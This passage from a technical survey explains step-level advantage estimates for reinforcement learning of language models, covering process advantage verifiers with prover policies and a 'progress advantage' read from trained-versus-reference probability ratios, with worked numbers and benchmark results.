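Two other methods use advantages for single steps but don't start from demonstrations. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) train *process advantage verifiers*, which score each line of a mathematical solution. As in VinePPO, the value of a partial solution is the probability of finishing it correctly. A step's advantage is the change it makes to that probability.

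They illustrate the difference between value and advantage with a search that can keep only a few partial solutions. One has a 60 per cent chance of success, and a new step lowers it to 55, an advantage of −5 points. Another has a 30 per cent chance, and a new step raises it to 50, an advantage of +20 points. Ranking by value favours the harmful step because it began from a better position.

Adding the model's own advantage to its training signal would achieve nothing, however. Ordinary policy-gradient training already weights each step by Q^π. Adding α times the advantage gives

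Q^π + αA^π = (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π

The last term is the same for every step the model could take from that state, so it doesn't affect the average update. The rest is the original signal multiplied by 1 + α, which only makes the update larger.

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure the advantage under a separate *prover policy*. A prover that almost always fails can't distinguish good steps from bad ones, and neither can one that succeeds after any step. One way to construct a prover is to let the model try K times and keep the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For example, if the model would succeed 10 per cent of the time after one step and 30 per cent after another, a prover with K = 2 would succeed 19 and 51 per cent of the time, which widens the gap between the steps from 20 to 32 percentage points.

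| Attempts K | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The difference is larger at K = 4 than at either extreme. K = 4 also worked best in the search experiments with the smallest model. The prover can be weaker than the model it trains, provided it distinguishes between the model's steps and doesn't disagree too much with the model about which are good.

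Disagreement matters because a step that is good for the prover can be bad for the learner. For example, *invest* and *wait* were bad for the learner that always leaves in G.

The method depends on crediting each step only with its own prover advantage. The prover's advantages over a whole solution sum to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start. If the learner maximised that sum, the prover would again only increase the weight on the outcome.

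The tests used Gemma 2 models on competition mathematics. With the same amount of computation, search guided by the verifiers was more than 8 per cent more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing the one scored highest by a model trained to judge final answers. In reinforcement learning, using the verifiers improved accuracy by more than 7 per cent over training on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy with about one sixth of the data. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for training the 9-billion-parameter model. Like VinePPO, the method needs problems with checkable answers and many sampled completions.

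### Reading the advantage from two versions of a model

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain an advantage without training a verifier. Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalises departures from a *reference model*, the version before this training, with a strength β. If the trained policy π* is optimal for this objective, then

A*(s,a) = β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

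They call this the *progress advantage*. If the trained model gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.2, the advantage is about 1.1β. Unlike the ordinary optimal advantage, it can be positive, because the value it is measured against includes the penalty.

The formula also holds when transitions are random, as they are for an agent that deals with websites or customers. To recover the reward, we would also need the state values, which the two models don't provide.

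Other methods use similar ratios during training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) starts from demonstrations. It compares the model's token probabilities with and without a demonstration in the prompt, and a token earns a positive reward if the demonstration makes it more likely. Under the paper's theory, this reward is valid only if the demonstration makes the model behave like the best next policy. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) treats the same kind of ratio as an advantage for each token, and *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the ratio between a model trained on preferences and its reference model.

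Oh and colleagues use the ratio to judge finished behaviour. In one test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and they used the progress advantage to select one attempt. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B. The greedy decoding column shows the rate when the agent made a single attempt and always chose its most probable token.

| Test | Average attempt | Greedy decoding | Progress advantage | Perfect selection |
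|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 (using tools) | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 26.4 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo (office tasks and others) | 89.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline (customer service) | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

The progress advantage averaged 62.1 per cent over the four tests, against 54.9 for the best trained reward model. But greedy decoding, with a single attempt, matched or beat it on two of the tests. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, although they report that one fixed choice still beat the other methods.

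They then used the score to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. On the airline tasks, a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one in 72 to 87 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On the retail tasks the figure was 66 to 72 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, did better than the score for three of the four models.

The formula assumes that the trained model is optimal and that the reference is the model that reinforcement learning started from. Companies rarely publish that intermediate version, so most of the tests used an earlier base model instead. To measure the effect of this substitution, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on two puzzle games and used the score to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, they chose a successful attempt on all 64 puzzles using the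 true reference, but using the base model improved on random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. In FrozenLake, where a move succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, both references gave similar improvements, and selection remained far from perfect.
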